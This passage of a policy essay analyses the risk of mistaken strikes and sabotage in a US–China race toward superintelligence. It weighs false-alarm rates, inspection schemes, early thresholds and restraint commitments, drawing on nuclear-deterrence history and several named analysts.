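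*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that either the United States or China would go to war to stop "ostensibly harmless activity" by a nuclear-armed rival, and expects policymakers to dismiss the danger as science fiction. Their scepticism would prevent justified strikes as well as many mistaken ones.

### Five conditions, applied to data centres

The five conditions that make the dilemma acute apply to AI infrastructure to different degrees. Hendrycks and Fearon disagree about one of them, whether failing to act would have severe consequences. If an attack could only delay the project, a state would also lose less by waiting.

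Mistakenly firing missiles at a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would kill far fewer people than a mistaken nuclear launch, but it could start a war that ended in a nuclear launch. Secretly spoiling two weeks of a harmless training run would do much less damage, unless the victim found out and retaliated.

The two cases differ most in how much time is available. A government watching an AI project might have weeks or months, enough to recheck the original intelligence and look for another source. But a long wait also brings more false alarms. If officials review a harmless project every month, and each review has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 72%. If both indicators have to agree, the chance is 11%.

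Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same collection that the main danger is the long period of uncertainty before such AI arrives, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies in effect that speed is itself dangerous, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. The monthly figures support Kreps on one point, since a shorter wait gives fewer chances for error. But the figures are calculated as if every review were equally good, and a fast race could leave officials with worse evidence each time.

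The fourth condition is that the force or its command is open to attack. Leaders considering a strike on a data centre would normally be alive and in contact with their forces, so they would have little reason to give commanders advance authority. But they might lose the option to strike. The RAND researchers add that a country that reached superintelligence first might be able to block the attack. Leaders could therefore feel the same pressure to act before it was too late as a president whose missiles are in vulnerable silos.

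The last condition, that deterrence needs visible readiness, is as hard to meet with hidden access to a data centre as with hidden access to a power grid. Leaders would therefore find it hardest to display the tools they would be most willing to use.

Nuclear launches and interference with AI projects also differ in two ways that the five conditions don't cover. A launch is close to all or nothing, while an attacker can interfere with an AI project gradually and can sometimes undo the damage. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that even stealing a rival's model counts as a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the rivals. Such a theft would have destroyed nothing if the project turned out to be harmless.

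The other difference is that no explosion would confirm that an AI project was about to become dangerous, which makes mistakes harder to avoid. Officials who ordered a mistaken strike might never discover the error, and might remember the strike as a success, because a wrecked data centre does not show what its owner would have built.

Checks against a rogue operator should weaken the threat less here than they do with nuclear weapons, because there is usually time for them. But the government might miss its chance to act if it waits for better evidence about the project.

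### Could thresholds, inspections and small steps help both sides?

A clearer threshold would help most if outsiders could see when a rival crossed it. Abecassis suggests much earlier thresholds, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Officials would then have to determine whether a rival had broken a rule, which is easier than determining whether its project threatened the world. Crossing such a threshold would be harder to hide, and a government that did not cross it could be more confident of being left alone.

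However, such a rule would also forbid many harmless projects. Abecassis accepts that it would delay some of the benefits of AI, because he wants to stop advanced development altogether. Governments that want those benefits might refuse to set the limit so early, or might hesitate to enforce it against a project that everyone knew was harmless.

Inspections could improve the evidence, as a second satellite does for missile warning. In the illustrative example, an inspection as good as the second indicator would raise a 32% suspicion to 81% if it found signs of danger and lower it back to 5% if it found none.

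Abecassis sees MAIM's plan for obtaining inspections as circular. Its supporters want to use the threat of attack to make rivals open their projects, but a government needs to see into a project to know when to carry out the threat. Rough intelligence might still support a rough threat, and that might be enough to begin talks. But those early months, when governments were making threats on poor evidence, would be the most dangerous.

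In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspectors could also act as spies. The two sides never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

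He then considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size. Companies would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint body would compare them with inventories of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. This would give each side warning without limiting what the other could build. It would also expose secrets, and Daley argues that better analysis makes this worse, because tools that detect more violations also reveal more about everything else. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic about arms control for AI, because its civilian and military uses are so entangled that checking one means looking into the other.

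Daley's bargain works only if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that expected this would have little reason to give its rival any warning. Inspections would therefore be easiest to arrange when countries were least worried about a rival gaining a permanent lead, which is the fear behind MAIM.

Limited first steps help in a different way, by making mistakes less damaging. If interfering with a project would do little lasting harm, a government can reasonably do it on weaker evidence and save missile strikes for cases where it is nearly certain. Hendrycks and Khoja also see early steps as messages that give the rival a chance to stop.

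The most deniable sabotage would carry no such message. Small attacks are also tempting, and Mueller thinks they are harder to deter than large ones because they seem to take little effort and carry little risk. He warns that a small war can grow into a big one. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret while both kept building at a slower pace. These were only a few games, but if governments behaved the same way, the attacks would become routine and stop carrying any message. Each side would probably also hide its work better, leaving the other with poorer evidence for the next decision.

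The country that is ahead could also make its rivals less afraid. Under what Patell and Guest call restraint, the United States would commit not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. Rivals may already doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it against them, so a modest increase in trust might be enough to keep them from attacking. But the promise would have to bind a future government that has far more power than the one that made it, and perhaps different aims. A country that could dominate the world might care little about public criticism for breaking a promise.

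Mazarr proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they disperse and protect their own so that an attack would not be worth trying. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to prevent conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. These measures would make a false alarm much less likely to end in a strike, but they would also leave rivals little chance of stopping a truly dangerous project by force. Mazarr accepts this risk because he expects superintelligence to come gradually, and in some fields long before others, so no single moment would let one country impose its will. Hendrycks and Khoja fear a much more sudden change, and if they are right, the promise would hold back a rival just when a strike was justified.
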